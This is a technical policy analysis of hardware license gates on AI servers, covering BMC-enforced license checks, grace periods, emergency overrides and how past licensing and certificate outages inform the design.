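A 30-day license needs a clock that the owner can't turn back. The BMC runs whenever the server has standby power, so it can count 30 days from the moment it created the challenge, without using the date. A cheap quartz crystal that was off by 50 parts per million would gain or lose only about two minutes in that time. The calendar clock on a server board is a poor choice because an administrator can usually set it, and so is a network time server, because the owner controls the network.

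Deliberate interference is a bigger concern. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might slow a clock by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply. If an owner halved the clock's speed, a 30-day license would last 60 days. Regular check-ins could expose this if the BMC included its count of elapsed time in each request. The authority would see that the BMC had counted three and a half days between requests that arrived a week apart.

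The count also stops when someone unplugs the server. The simplest response is to cancel the license, as Petrie's chips do when they lose power. The BMC could instead save the count to protected memory every hour, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest for a similar counter. An owner could gain almost an hour each time by cutting the power just before a save, but restarting the host every hour would make a long training run impractical.

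### Tying the license to the server's GPUs

A server's license covers specific GPUs only if it lists them. The BMC could collect the GPUs' identities before the first check-in and include them in the request, and the authority could put the list in the license. At each start, the BMC would send every GPU a random number. Each GPU would sign the number with the key Nvidia fused into the chip, and the BMC would check the signatures against the list. Server roots of trust already have a standard for this exchange, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM).

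In Ansari's description, a protected area of the CPU checks H100 attestation reports. The manufacturer would therefore have to add a way for the BMC to request and verify these reports itself, presumably through the controller on the GPU board.

The order of events is also awkward, because a GPU can't respond to queries until main power is on. The BMC would have to check the license, turn on main power and then query the GPUs. On boards where the BMC controls the CPU's reset line, it could hold the CPU in reset until the GPUs had responded. On other boards, it would have to let the host start, then cut the power if a response was wrong.

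Repairs would also complicate the check, because if one of the eight GPUs failed, its replacement would not be on the list. O'Gara and colleagues raise a similar open question about groups of chips that are allowed to communicate only with each other. The license could accept any seven of the eight listed GPUs, which would keep the server running until the next check-in updated the list.

A GPU list wouldn't disable a GPU the owner had moved to a server without a gate. It would only reveal that the GPU was missing from its original server. The BMC might be able to act against an unlisted GPU in its own server, though. AMI (2024), which sells BMC firmware, advertises a package for Nvidia GPUs that can enable and disable individual devices while the server runs. If disabling a GPU this way stops it from computing, the BMC could block the unlisted one and leave the others working.

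### Check-ins over a network or by hand

The license and the request each stay the same whether they are sent over a cable or carried by hand. Both are signed, so neither side has to trust the network or person delivering them.

If the check ran over a network, the operator would probably run a relay that collected requests from the BMCs on its internal network and forwarded them to the authority. The example cluster of 2,048 servers, checking in weekly, would send about 293 requests a day. Sending licenses to many BMCs at once is already routine. Dell's License Manager, for example, does this with the licenses that unlock features on Dell's BMCs.

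At an isolated site, someone would copy the requests onto a drive, take it to a connected computer and return with the licenses. If each license took up a kilobyte, the licenses for the whole cluster would take up about two megabytes. The BMCs would have to keep their challenges until the licenses arrived. If a server lost standby power in the meantime, its license would be useless unless the BMC had saved the challenge.

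Petrie's 2024 design avoids this round trip. The owner sends a list of chip identities once, by email if necessary, and the regulator can sign several numbered licenses for each chip in advance. This is easier for the owner, but the regulator can't revoke licenses it has already issued. If it issued six months' worth, the owner could run the chips for at least six months after the regulator changed its mind. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a reliable calendar clock would let a license carry a date after which the chip could not activate it. That would stop owners from saving licenses for later, but unexpired licenses would still work.

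### Boot gate or runtime gate

A boot gate can't interrupt a running job. Operators would like this limit, but it also means the gate has no effect on a server that never restarts. Petrie's chip design doesn't have this gap because its meter can reach zero in the middle of a job.

How much the gap matters depends on how often AI servers restart, and good public figures are hard to find. The table shows how many of the 2,048 servers would still be running at different times after their licenses expired. It assumes that restarts happen at random and that the boot gate, the only control, blocks every server that restarts.

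| Average time between restarts | Running after 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 753 | 102 | 5 |
| 90 days | 1,467 | 753 | 277 |
| 365 days | 1,886 | 1,600 | 1,251 |

An owner who expected to lose the license would put off software updates and any other restart that could wait. The relevant rate is therefore how often servers must restart, for example after a crash or hardware failure. If this happened once a year per server, more than half the cluster would still be running six months later. The owner would have to keep adjusting large training jobs as the cluster shrank, but 1,251 servers still have about 10,000 GPUs.

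A runtime gate would close the gap. The BMC could compare its count with the license term every minute and act when the time ran out. However, a fault in the licensing system could then stop a server in the middle of a job, and the gate would work only while the BMC was working.

A license meant to stop an uncooperative owner within a predictable time needs a runtime gate, which checks the license while the server is running. A boot gate, which checks it only at startup, might be enough to make stolen servers useless, because a thief has to unplug them.

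### One server from first boot to refusal

Suppose that licenses last 30 days, the BMC requests a new one every 7 days, and the authority answers on the same day. Each new license replaces the old one and runs for 30 days from its own challenge. The 30-day term leaves room for missed check-ins.

On day 0, a technician plugs in a new server. The BMC starts on standby power, its root of trust verifies the firmware, and the BMC finds that it has no license. It ignores the power button, creates a challenge and sends a request. Once the license arrives and passes the BMC's check, the next press of the button starts the server.

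| Day | What happens | Current license expires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The BMC gets its first license and the server starts | Day 30 |
| 7 | The BMC renews the license | Day 37 |
| 14 | The BMC renews the license | Day 44 |
| 21 | The BMC renews the license | Day 51 |
| 24 | The authority decides not to renew again | Day 51 |
| 28 | The authority rejects the request, but the server keeps running | Day 51 |
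| 40 | The server crashes and restarts normally | Day 51 |
| 51 | The license expires: a runtime gate acts, a boot gate does nothing | Expired |
| 75 | The operator restarts the server for a repair, and a boot gate keeps it off | Expired |

In this example, the authority's decision takes effect after 27 days with a runtime gate, though the delay could be from 23 to 30 days depending on how recently the server had renewed. With a boot gate, the decision takes effect after 51 days, and it would take longer if the operator put off the repair. Whether a runtime gate should slow the server, stop it at once or allow a grace period on day 51 is a separate choice.

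The same numbers determine how many check-ins a lawful operator can miss. A server that renewed on day 21 could miss its check-ins on days 28, 35 and 42 and still renew on day 49, two days before the license expired. A 10-day license would cut the authority's delay to between 3 and 10 days, but an operator who missed one check-in would have only three days to fix the problem.

### Existing products and patents

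IBM has sold hardware activation for years under the name Capacity on Demand. A customer can buy a Power server with more processor cores and memory installed than it has paid to use. To turn on the rest, the customer buys an activation code for that particular machine and enters it through the management console. This is a strong precedent for hardware that stays off until its maker supplies a code, although the server itself runs without the code and a permanent activation needs no renewal. O'Gara and colleagues cite a similar product for individual chips, Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells licenses that unlock extra functions.

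Dell's BMC licenses are closer in mechanism but cover less. According to Dell's *OpenManage Licensing Guide*, the BMC rejects a license bought for a different generation of server, so it already checks whether a license fits the machine. The license mostly unlocks management features. When a customer posting as OVERLAPS (2022) asked on Dell's forum how to make a newly installed GPU fully usable, a Dell employee replied that the GPU already worked and that the license applied to the GPU section of the BMC.

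Dell also owns a patent on a BMC that can slow GPUs according to a license. The application, *Power Throttling of High Performance Computing (HPC) Platform Components* (US 2023/0122697), was published on 20 April 2023, and Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2023* lists the resulting patent, US 11,815,967, as granted on 14 November 2023. When the server draws too much power or overheats, the BMC signals the controller on the GPU tray to slow some GPUs more than others. A policy or license can determine the order and the amounts, but an expired license doesn't trigger the slowdown. A runtime gate could use much of the same machinery, but its designers would have to add that trigger and keep the owner from switching it off.

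Another patent application, *License Management In Pre-boot Environments*, comes closest to a boot gate in its timing, because the server obtains or verifies a license before any operating system has finished booting. The BMC can store the license. However, the host's boot firmware takes part in the process, so the host already has power. The license also enables a feature of one component instead of the whole server.

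## What should a server do when its license lapses or cannot be checked?

The server in the last example lost its license on day 51 because the authority decided not to renew it. It would also have lost its license if a broken internet link had blocked every check-in for a month. A simple gate would stop the server in both cases. Whether the gate should stop it depends on why the check failed, which the BMC often can't determine.

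### Four reasons a check can fail

The authority may have refused the license. Usually that would mean the owner had broken a rule, but Petrie also suggests that regulators could delay licenses for more owners, including some who had done nothing wrong, if someone found very dangerous capabilities in a frontier AI system. In both cases the authority wants the server to stop, and the only reason to wait is to let the operator save work and move any essential service elsewhere.

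A license can also expire even though the authority would have renewed it, for example because the operator's relay failed unnoticed or a required report was late. The server should therefore warn the operator early, then restrict service gradually, and restore full service as soon as a new license arrives.

If the authority is unreachable, the operator may still be following all the rules, so the server should keep running on its current license while the operator looks for another way to get the next one. In the last example, with 30-day licenses and weekly check-ins, a server that misses its first check-in still has 23 days left on its license.

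Finally, the hardware that checks the license may be faulty. A clock can drift, or the memory holding the license can become corrupt. Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* describes a clock problem in the company's licensing system for virtual GPUs. A machine can't get a license if its clock and the license server's differ by more than ten minutes, often because one of them missed a daylight saving change. Faults like these should be repaired, but they can look exactly like tampering. Petrie suggests that a chip whose usage meters disagree should discard the rest of its current license, which is a sensible response to an attack but a harsh one if a part has simply worn out.

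A refusal and an unreachable authority are the hardest two cases to tell apart. The authority could sign its refusals, but an owner could block a refusal as easily as a stop command, and the BMC would then get no answer to its request, as in a network outage. If the BMC stopped the server early whenever it received a refusal, it would penalize only the owners who let refusals through.

The BMC therefore has to follow the same timetable in both cases, and the authority has to treat them differently. The authority knows which operators it has refused, so it can send a license by courier to a hospital that has lost its connection and withhold one from an owner it has turned down.

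### Fail closed and fail open

A gate fails closed if it stops the server when it can't confirm the license, and fails open if it lets the server keep running. Engineers often ask for a "fail-safe" design, which could mean either here. When the power fails, an electric lock on a fire exit should open, but one on a bank vault should stay shut.

Stopping the server is the safe choice for a regulator worried about a dangerous training run, but it may be harmful if a hospital uses the server to read scans or a grid operator uses it to forecast demand. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attacks on AI computing could cause significant harm once AI runs essential services. A mistaken shutdown could do the same. A careful hospital would have a backup server, but the backup would probably need a license from the same authority, so both servers would stop if the authority were offline for long enough.

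When a license cannot be checked, the workable compromise is for the gate to fail open (let the server run) for a fixed time and then fail closed (block it). A 30-day license with weekly check-ins already does this. An owner could defeat a gate that always failed open by unplugging the network cable, but if the gate failed closed at the first missed check-in, an outage in the authority's network connection could stop every server.

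A server that has never had a license is different. Nobody depends on it yet, so it can fail closed from the start.

### From an alert to a power cut

The BMC has a range of responses available once the time runs out. The table lists them from mildest to harshest.

| Response | What the operator loses | How fast it acts | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an alert | Nothing | As fast as someone reads it | Nothing to reverse |
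| Refuse the next boot | Any server that restarts | Days to years | New license, then power on |
| Cap GPU power | Speed | Seconds | Lift the cap, with no restart |
| Disable some GPUs | Jobs on those GPUs and their share of the capacity | Probably seconds | Enable them again, perhaps with a restart |
| Shut down in order | Computing time while the server is off | Minutes to hours | New license, then power on |
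| Cut power at once | Computing time and all unsaved work | Seconds | New license, power on and possibly repair damaged files |

Alerts are easy to add, but vendors don't always make them useful. HP's *License Server Offline Administrators Guide*, which covers remote desktop software, says that users get no indication that they are in a grace period, so an administrator has to check the logs or run a command. A BMC could show the number of days left next to the temperature readings that operators already monitor.

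Refusing the next boot lets the running job continue, which makes this option attractive when a license lapses through an honest mistake. However, it gives the operator a reason not to restart, even to install a security update. As the last section showed, an owner who avoids restarts could keep most of a cluster running for months.

A power cap is easier to notice and to undo. On the Nvidia server described earlier, the lowest setting would cut the eight GPUs' combined maximum power from 8 kilowatts to 1.6. Since one slow server can hold up a whole training run, a cap puts useful pressure on an operator who is cheating, but it causes serious disruption if the BMC applies it by mistake.

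Disabling some of a server's GPUs is a weaker option. A job that needs all eight will crash, but an owner with many servers can keep using the remaining GPUs. It is also unclear how many BMCs could do this.

An orderly shutdown achieves the regulator's aim with little extra disruption to the operator. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state from which the run can resume. The BMC could send a warning a day ahead, signal the operating system to shut down at the set time, and force the power off half an hour later if the server was still running.

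Cutting power without warning loses everything since the last checkpoint. If the example cluster saved its work every hour, a cut would waste half an hour on average across 16,384 GPUs, or about 8,200 GPU-hours. It can also leave other systems in a mess. Nvidia's *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off* describes virtual machines that lose power before returning their licenses to a shared pool. Those licenses stay unavailable for seven days, and the pool can run dry. (A license that names one server avoids this particular problem.)

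Stopping the server half an hour sooner gains little, because the authority's decision has already taken weeks to reach it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that hardware could automatically shut down large clusters that exceed a compute threshold. Speed would matter more in that case than for an ordinary expired license, because a run might be close to finishing.

### Slowing the GPUs instead of stopping them

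A GPU with an expired license could also run at a small fraction of its normal speed. At 1%, for example, the 2,048-server cluster would do the work of about 164 GPUs, and a 30-day training run would take more than eight years. The operator could still test the hardware and copy data off it.

Running at 1% speed would be much less help to a hospital. A model that normally answered in two seconds would take over three minutes, which might be tolerable for a report due tomorrow but not in an emergency room. The fallback also becomes less restrictive the more GPUs an owner has, since 100,000 GPUs at 1% speed equal 1,000 at full speed.

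A BMC probably couldn't impose this limit through its power controls, because Nvidia's lowest power setting still allows useful work. The GPU would have to enforce the limit itself. According to Ansari, RAND observed that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers, and that designers could add logic to cap each at a maximum set by the license. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip but also the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

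### Cooling and monitoring have to stay on

None of these responses should interfere with cooling. A server still produces heat under a power cap or while saving its work before a shutdown, and in many servers the BMC sets the fan speeds. In a liquid-cooled rack, one pump may serve several machines, so stopping it over one server's license could overheat licensed servers.

The BMC also needs to keep its standby power and network connection. Without them it couldn't receive the license that would end the shutdown, and the operator couldn't tell remotely whether the license had expired or the power supply had broken. Cisco's Meraki division, which sells cloud-managed network equipment, follows the same principle. According to Meraki's *Co-Term License Problem*, equipment shut down over licensing stops carrying customers' traffic but still exchanges management traffic, so it can detect when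 the customer has fixed the problem.

### Staged responses already in use

Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share a physical GPU, is the closest commercial example. In the version for AI and other computing work, the software lets a machine that starts without a license run at full capability for 20 minutes, then reduces its computing performance to an idle level. A licensed machine that loses contact with the license server gets seven days by default before its performance starts to fall. Both return to full capability as soon as they get a valid license.

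Nvidia's products for virtual desktops have an extra stage, with performance dropping after 20 minutes without a license and again after 24 hours. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for an older release, the first drop caps graphics at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs. The second lowers the cap to 3 frames per second and stops CUDA from working, which would end most AI jobs.

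Meraki allows a longer grace period but then imposes a harsher penalty. A customer with too few licenses, or whose licenses have reached their shared end date, gets 30 days of normal service and weekly reminder emails, although the administrator can't see how many days are left. After that, Meraki shuts down the customer's whole Meraki organization, even if only one device lacked a license. Newer Meraki subscriptions also allow 30 days but aim to limit the effect on the rest of the network. An AI license authority would face the same choice if an operator could account for only 2,047 of its 2,048 servers. It could refuse one license, which would be proportionate if the server was lost, or refuse all of them, which might be proportionate if the operator was smuggling servers.

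Intel On Demand has no staged response to a lapse. The license format that Intel (2022) documented covers one-time and metered upgrades to a processor and contains no expiry date. Without a license, the extra features stay off and the rest of the processor works normally. Activating a license requires a cold reboot to complete, according to the Linux kernel (2022) documentation.

Intel's format limits the number of failed activation attempts between power cycles. This slows down an attacker, but the same limit in a BMC gate could lock out an operator who loaded a corrupt license file a few times. Intel seems to have discontinued the product. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, after customers complained about paying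 extra for circuits already in their processors.

All three are commercial systems whose makers mainly want customers to renew. The systems show that staged responses are practical in ordinary use, but not that such responses would stop an owner determined to keep training a model.

### How long should the grace period be?

For an owner who has been refused a license, a grace period has the same effect as a longer license. If a 30-day license has a three-day grace period, the authority's decision takes effect after 26 to 33 days instead of 23 to 30, as it would with a 33-day license and no grace period.

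The grace period is still useful if the server behaves differently during it. Suppose the BMC capped the GPUs' power when the license expired and shut the server down three days later. An operator who had missed a month of alerts would almost certainly notice the slowdown and have three days to fix the problem before the server shut down. Most of the allowance for network trouble should be in the license term, when the server runs at full speed, and the grace period can be short.

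The rule for restarting the grace period matters more than its length. HP's software has a seven-day grace period that starts at the first failed check and resets whenever the connection returns. If a BMC reset its count after any contact with the authority, an owner could connect briefly once a week, be refused a new license and still get another seven days. Only a new license should reset the count. Nvidia's 20-minute grace period begins when the virtual machine starts, so a BMC that copied this rule would give an owner another 20 minutes after every restart.

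A grace period for hardware faults needs its own limits. If the clock is broken, the BMC can't use it to time the three days and would need a second counter, perhaps in the root-of-trust chip. The BMC should also allow only one such grace period per license, or an owner who learned to trigger the fault could keep getting new ones indefinitely.

### Emergency overrides

An override lets a server run for a limited time without a valid license. In Meraki's mild version, an administrator can restart the 30-day grace period once after a license expires by clicking a button in Meraki's online dashboard. But a similar button run by the license authority would not work when the authority was unreachable.

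An override for that situation has to be on site beforehand. The authority could sign a few 72-hour emergency codes for each server, and the operator could keep them in a safe. Nvidia already supports something similar for ordinary use by letting customers install a license file locally on a machine without a network connection. Each emergency code is a license issued in advance, and the authority can't revoke it.

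Two named employees might have to approve each use, with one of them standing at the server. Being physically present would take little effort at a hospital with ten servers. At five minutes a server, one technician would need about 170 hours to cover the example cluster, but ten technicians could finish in two days. The requirement would therefore discourage casual misuse but do little to stop a determined owner.

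The BMC would record the time, the code and the reason in a log that the administrator couldn't erase, and would include the record in its next license request. The authority could then ask for an explanation before renewing. This would deter only operators who want another license, so it wouldn't restrain an owner who has already been refused one.

For that owner, the only real limit is the number of codes. Two 72-hour codes add six days before a refused server stops. If the authority issued two new codes every year and the owner saved them all for five years, they would add 30 days. Each new license should therefore cancel and replace any unused codes, so that an operator never holds more than two valid ones.

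Operators could also misuse override codes without saving them up. An operator might use a code every time its network failed instead of fixing the network. A yearly limit on uses would stop that. A company might also run a small medical service on a training cluster so that the whole cluster qualified for emergency treatment. The authority could prevent this by giving codes only to servers that the operator had registered in advance for essential work, and by having the BMC cap their power while a code was in use, provided the service could still run at the reduced speed.

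Long licenses for a small number of registered servers would better protect hospitals and grid operators. They would rarely need an override, and a general pause on training wouldn't have to include them.

### A response for each event

The table assumes 30-day licenses, weekly check-ins, a runtime gate and a three-day grace period at reduced power. During the grace period, the BMC would refuse restarts unless someone used an emergency code.

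| Event | While the license is valid | After it expires | Emergency code | How to restore service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License refused | Run normally, alert the operator and allow time to appeal | Cap power for three days, then shut down in order | Not justified, but any code already on site would work | The authority reverses its decision and signs a license |
| License expired through an oversight | Send alerts from the first missed check-in | Cap power for three days, then shut down in order | Only for registered essential services | The operator completes the renewal |
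| Authority unreachable | Run normally, send alerts and accept a license delivered by hand | Cap power for three days, then shut down in order | Yes, for registered essential services | A license arrives by any route |
| Fault in the checking hardware | Cap power and refuse restarts for up to three days, then shut down in order | The same, with no second grace period | Yes, if the BMC can still verify the code; otherwise move the work to another server | The operator repairs the part and the authority replaces the license |

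## How often would the gate stop lawful operators by mistake?

The gate stops a lawful operator's server whenever the old license runs out before a new one arrives. Mistakes that affect one server at a time would probably go unnoticed among the hardware failures that AI clusters already have. A mistake that affects every server at once is much more worrying, and companies that run comparable systems have made several.

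### How long can the authority be offline?

Let V be the length of a license (its validity), R the time between check-ins (the renewal interval) and G the grace period. When the authority goes offline, the server in most danger is the one that was just about to check in. Its license is already R old, so V − R remains, and then the grace period starts. An outage stops nobody as long as it lasts no longer than:

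V − R + G

Now take an owner whom the authority has decided to refuse. If a server renewed moments before the decision, it has a full license left and can run for up to:

V + G

| License (V) | Check-in interval (R) | Grace period (G) | Longest outage that stops nobody | Longest a refused owner can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 days | None | 23 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | None | 29 days | 30 days |
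| 24 hours | 1 hour | None | 23 hours | 24 hours |

Each day added to V or G adds a day of tolerance and also delays enforcement by a day.

Only R, which sets how often servers check in, changes the trade-off. With daily check-ins instead of weekly ones, the authority could shorten the license from 30 days to 24, and servers would still keep running through a 23-day outage. More frequent check-ins also mean more traffic. If the 2,048-server example cluster checked in hourly, it would send 49,152 requests a day, compared with 293 for weekly check-ins. A network could easily carry that many requests, but couriers could not.

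The outage formula assumes that the BMC keeps retrying after a failed check-in. If it tried only once a week, a 30-day license would be guaranteed to cover outages of up to 21 days, because the last attempt before expiry would fall on day 28. The formula also assumes a runtime gate, since a boot gate stops only the servers that restart.

### One server refused by mistake

Suppose each server has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of a wrongful refusal that nobody fixes before the license expires, perhaps because the authority's registry contains a mistyped serial number. The chance that at least one of the 2,048 servers stops in a given month is then 1 − 0.9999^2,048, or about 18.5%. If the chance per server is 1 in 100,000, that figure falls to about 2%. On average, the cluster would lose a server about every five months at the higher rate and every four years at the lower one.

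Nobody has run such a gate, so the rate is unknown. It would depend heavily on V − R, the time the operator has to phone the authority and get the mistake corrected. If 1 server in 1,000 got a wrongful refusal each month and operators resolved nine in ten of them within 23 days, 1 server in 10,000 would stop each month. With 24-hour licenses, operators would have 23 hours, possibly over a weekend. If they fixed almost none in time, the cluster would lose about two servers a month.

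### What one stopped server does to a training run

Most large training runs are synchronous. Each GPU does its share of a step, then the GPUs combine their results before any of them starts the next step. If one server goes offline, the rest wait for results that never arrive.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how training restarts at Meta after an interruption. Every GPU has to return to the last checkpoint and rebuild its connections, because the communication software typically needs a complete list of members when it starts. With close to 100,000 GPUs, this takes up to 10 minutes. If it took as long on the example cluster, a single wrongful stop would waste about 2,700 GPU-hours, plus the work done since the last checkpoint.

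Operators already deal with frequent interruptions. In a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 141 a month. Meta's older Llama 3 run, on up to 16,384 GPUs, was interrupted more often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about 233 a month. A wrongful-stop rate of 1 in 10,000 would add only 0.2 stops a month, which is very small compared with either monthly figure. The gate would have to stop about 7 in 10,000 servers a month by mistake to add even 1% to the 141 interruptions.

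Cluster size doesn't change the comparison much, since wrongful stops and other failures both increase with the number of servers. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link in a 100,000-GPU cluster failed once in five years, the first failure would probably come within half an hour. Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of that size. If the gate wrongly stopped 1 in 10,000 servers each month, the cluster's 12,500 eight-GPU servers would average 1.25 wrongful stops a month.

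A wrongful refusal differs from a broken GPU in that the operator can't repair it. Meta keeps spare GPUs on standby to replace failed ones, and an operator could do the same with licensed servers if the authority licensed idle machines. Training software is also becoming more tolerant of server failures. Salpekar and colleagues split a job into replicas of thousands of GPUs each, so that when a server fails, only its replica has to restart while the others continue. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

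### When the authority makes the mistake

The calculations so far assume that each fault affects one server independently of the others. A fault that affected all 2,048 servers together, with the same monthly chance of 1 in 10,000, would stop the same number of servers on average. But it would stop them all on the same day, including the spares, and perhaps every other operator's servers as well. At that rate, such a fault would occur about once in 833 years, but real licensing and security systems fail far more often than that.

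In August 2007, Microsoft's servers began rejecting genuine copies of Windows. According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, someone had mistakenly sent unfinished code to the live servers. Engineers rolled the code back in less than 30 minutes. That fixed the activation of new copies, but checks on existing copies kept failing, and Microsoft lacked the monitoring to detect this. The problem lasted from about 3:30 PM on a Friday to 11:15 AM on Saturday and affected fewer than 12,000 systems, according to Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007). Those computers lost some features and displayed a warning that Windows was not genuine, but they kept working.

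Microsoft had planned for an outage by having Windows pass the check whenever the servers were down. That didn't help here because the servers were up but returning wrong results. Amazon's cloud business had the same problem 18 years later. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that its support site would skip a check on customers' accounts if the checking system failed to respond. In October 2025 that system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

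Wrong refusals do less harm under the BMC design, because a refusal doesn't cancel the license a server already has. Even with 24-hour licenses, nearly 20 hours of wrong refusals, as in 2007, wouldn't stop any operator, though the margin would be only about three hours. Faulty licenses are more dangerous, because if the authority's software signed licenses with a term of zero days, and each one replaced a good license, servers would stop at their next check-in. The BMC should therefore keep the old license until it has confirmed that the new one expires later.

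An authority can also harm lawful customers by following its own rules. In October 2026 the web company GoDaddy had to cancel about 400,000 certificates, the signed files that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website. No attack was involved, and the company's report in Mozilla's *GoDaddy* explains that the certificates contained policy details that didn't match GoDaddy's published documents. Industry rules require an issuer to cancel such certificates within five days. GoDaddy had canceled 170,566 by the deadline, according to its updates on Mozilla's public incident tracker, and it finished by 22 October. *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) puts the final count at 403,643, of which 25,576 had already expired. The holders included the government of Gibraltar, whose visitors could see security warnings or lose access to the sites. A license authority would do better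 with a rule that lets it correct clerical errors at the next renewal.

### When the fault is already in the servers

A longer license gives no protection if the software that checks it is broken.

At 4:30 AM on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in network software that the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson had supplied to the British mobile operator O2, and the software failed. *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the UK regulator Ofcom, says the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. Finding a fix took about 12 of those hours. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traced the failure to two versions of the software, which were in use in several countries. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reported that the failure also affected SoftBank in Japan.

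Ericsson had written the certificate into the software, and O2 didn't know it was there. Ofcom judged O2's acceptance tests robust but found that they weren't designed to catch an error like this. Backup equipment running the same software version would have failed at the same minute.

A license gate could have the same problem if the BMC trusted the authority's signing key only through a certificate with an expiry date. After that date, the BMC would reject valid licenses. Large companies still seem to miss expiry dates. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reports that an error message during a Microsoft email outage on 31 August 2026 cited an expired internal certificate, although Microsoft had confirmed the outage but not its cause.

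The closest case to a boot gate going wrong is a failure at VMware, whose software runs many virtual machines on one server. VMware had left a time limit meant for test versions in a finished release, ESX 3.5 Update 2, and when the limit expired on 12 August 2008, virtual machines would not power on. Lowe (2008), in *Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2*, noted that machines already running should be fine. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) gives a target of 6 PM Pacific time the same day for an emergency patch, but no count of affected customers.

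In the meantime, customers could set the server's clock back, but this could break databases and mail servers that depended on the correct time. When someone asked whether VMware could issue a patch to open a licensing backdoor, the company answered, "There is no licensing backdoor in our code." A well-built license gate would leave such a customer worse off, because it would also have no backdoor and the owner couldn't turn back its clock.

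The BMC design counts elapsed time instead of using the date, so it would avoid VMware's exact mistake. But counters have bugs too. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds returns to zero after 49.7 days. If the license code handled that badly, all BMCs that started on the same day would fail together about seven weeks later, and a short test would miss the bug.

The usual defense is a staged rollout, which means installing new firmware on a few servers and watching them before updating the rest. A staged rollout didn't prevent Google's failure of 12 June 2025. Google had released new code region by region for a service that checks requests against customers' policies, but the faulty part didn't run until a policy record with blank fields arrived. Google's systems copied that record worldwide within seconds, according to the passage of Google's report that Willison (2025) quotes, and the checking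 software crashed everywhere. A license with an unexpected blank field could crash BMCs in the same way, so the authority would have to stage changes to the license format as carefully as changes to the firmware.

### When every server asks at once

Fixing the original fault can set off another one. In the same Google outage, engineers had a way to turn off the faulty check and rolled it out within 40 minutes. But in some larger regions, the restarting tasks then overloaded a database they depended on, according to the copy of Google's report on the status page of Ventrata, a booking-software company. O2 restored its services gradually to avoid a similar overload.

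Amazon's October 2025 outage is the nearest thing to a test of mass license renewal. To keep its lease on each physical server, an Amazon management system has to check in with that server every few minutes. Without a current lease, a server keeps running its existing virtual machines but can't start new ones, much like a server behind a boot gate. At 11:48 PM on 19 October, a database that the check-ins relied on became unreachable, and leases began to time out.

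Engineers restored the database after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The management system then tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers at once. Attempts timed out, each failure added another attempt to the queue, and the system stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and every server had a lease again about three hours after the database recovered.

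Licenses must last through both an outage and the time it takes to clear the backlog of renewals afterward. If renewing everyone takes three hours, a 24-hour license with hourly check-ins can survive an outage of 20 hours instead of 23.

A site-wide power cut is even more disruptive when the BMC cancels its license on losing standby power, as in the simplest of the clock designs. Every server is then without a license when power returns, and V − R + G gives no protection. An authority that could handle ten requests a second would relicense the example cluster in under four minutes, but would need almost 28 hours if a regional blackout had cut power to a million servers. Saving the license and the elapsed time in protected memory would avoid most of these delays.

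Some smaller design choices would also help reduce mistaken stops. Each BMC should wait a random time before its first request. It should reuse the same challenge when it retries, because a new one would make a late reply to the old one useless and could recreate Amazon's endless queue. The relay that forwards requests should run on a machine without a license gate, since otherwise it may have to fetch a license for itself before it can start.

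Automatic repair tools can make a boot gate do more damage. During the Amazon outage, some database clusters couldn't refresh their credentials, so Amazon's automation tried to replace their servers. The replacements couldn't start, and some clusters remained unavailable until the early hours of 21 October, even though their original servers were not broken. An operator with a boot gate would want to switch off automatic restarts as soon as licenses began to run out.

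### Repair, resale and orphaned hardware

Repairs are probably the largest source of individual mistakes. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM's AI clusters, and many of these failures needed the vendor's help. If those are rates per server, the example cluster would have 41 to 102 failures a month. A new GPU changes the list in the license, and a new motherboard or BMC module may change the server's identity. If the paperwork was wrong in 1% of these cases, there would be between 0.4 and 1 wrongful refusals a month, two to five times as many as a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce. The harm would be smaller than that suggests, because a server under repair has already left the training run and the mistake would only delay its return.

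If a replacement BMC isn't in the authority's registry when a technician installs it, the repaired server will stay off until the BMC is registered.

Resale is harder to accommodate because the authority approves the owner as well as the machine. In the design that cancels a license when the server loses standby power, a used server reaches its buyer unlicensed and stays off until the authority approves the new owner. This is deliberate, since O'Gara and colleagues list the theft and diversion of chips among the reasons for licensing them. But an honest buyer could pay for a server and then learn that the authority won't license it. Requiring approval before the sale would prevent that, and would also give the authority a veto over second-hand sales.

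A server is orphaned when nobody is left to sign the licenses or firmware it needs. If the license authority closed without a successor, every licensed server would stop within V + G. If a server manufacturer closed, its servers could keep running at first because the authority could still sign their licenses. But no one could sign new firmware when the BMC later needed a bug fix or a new authority key.

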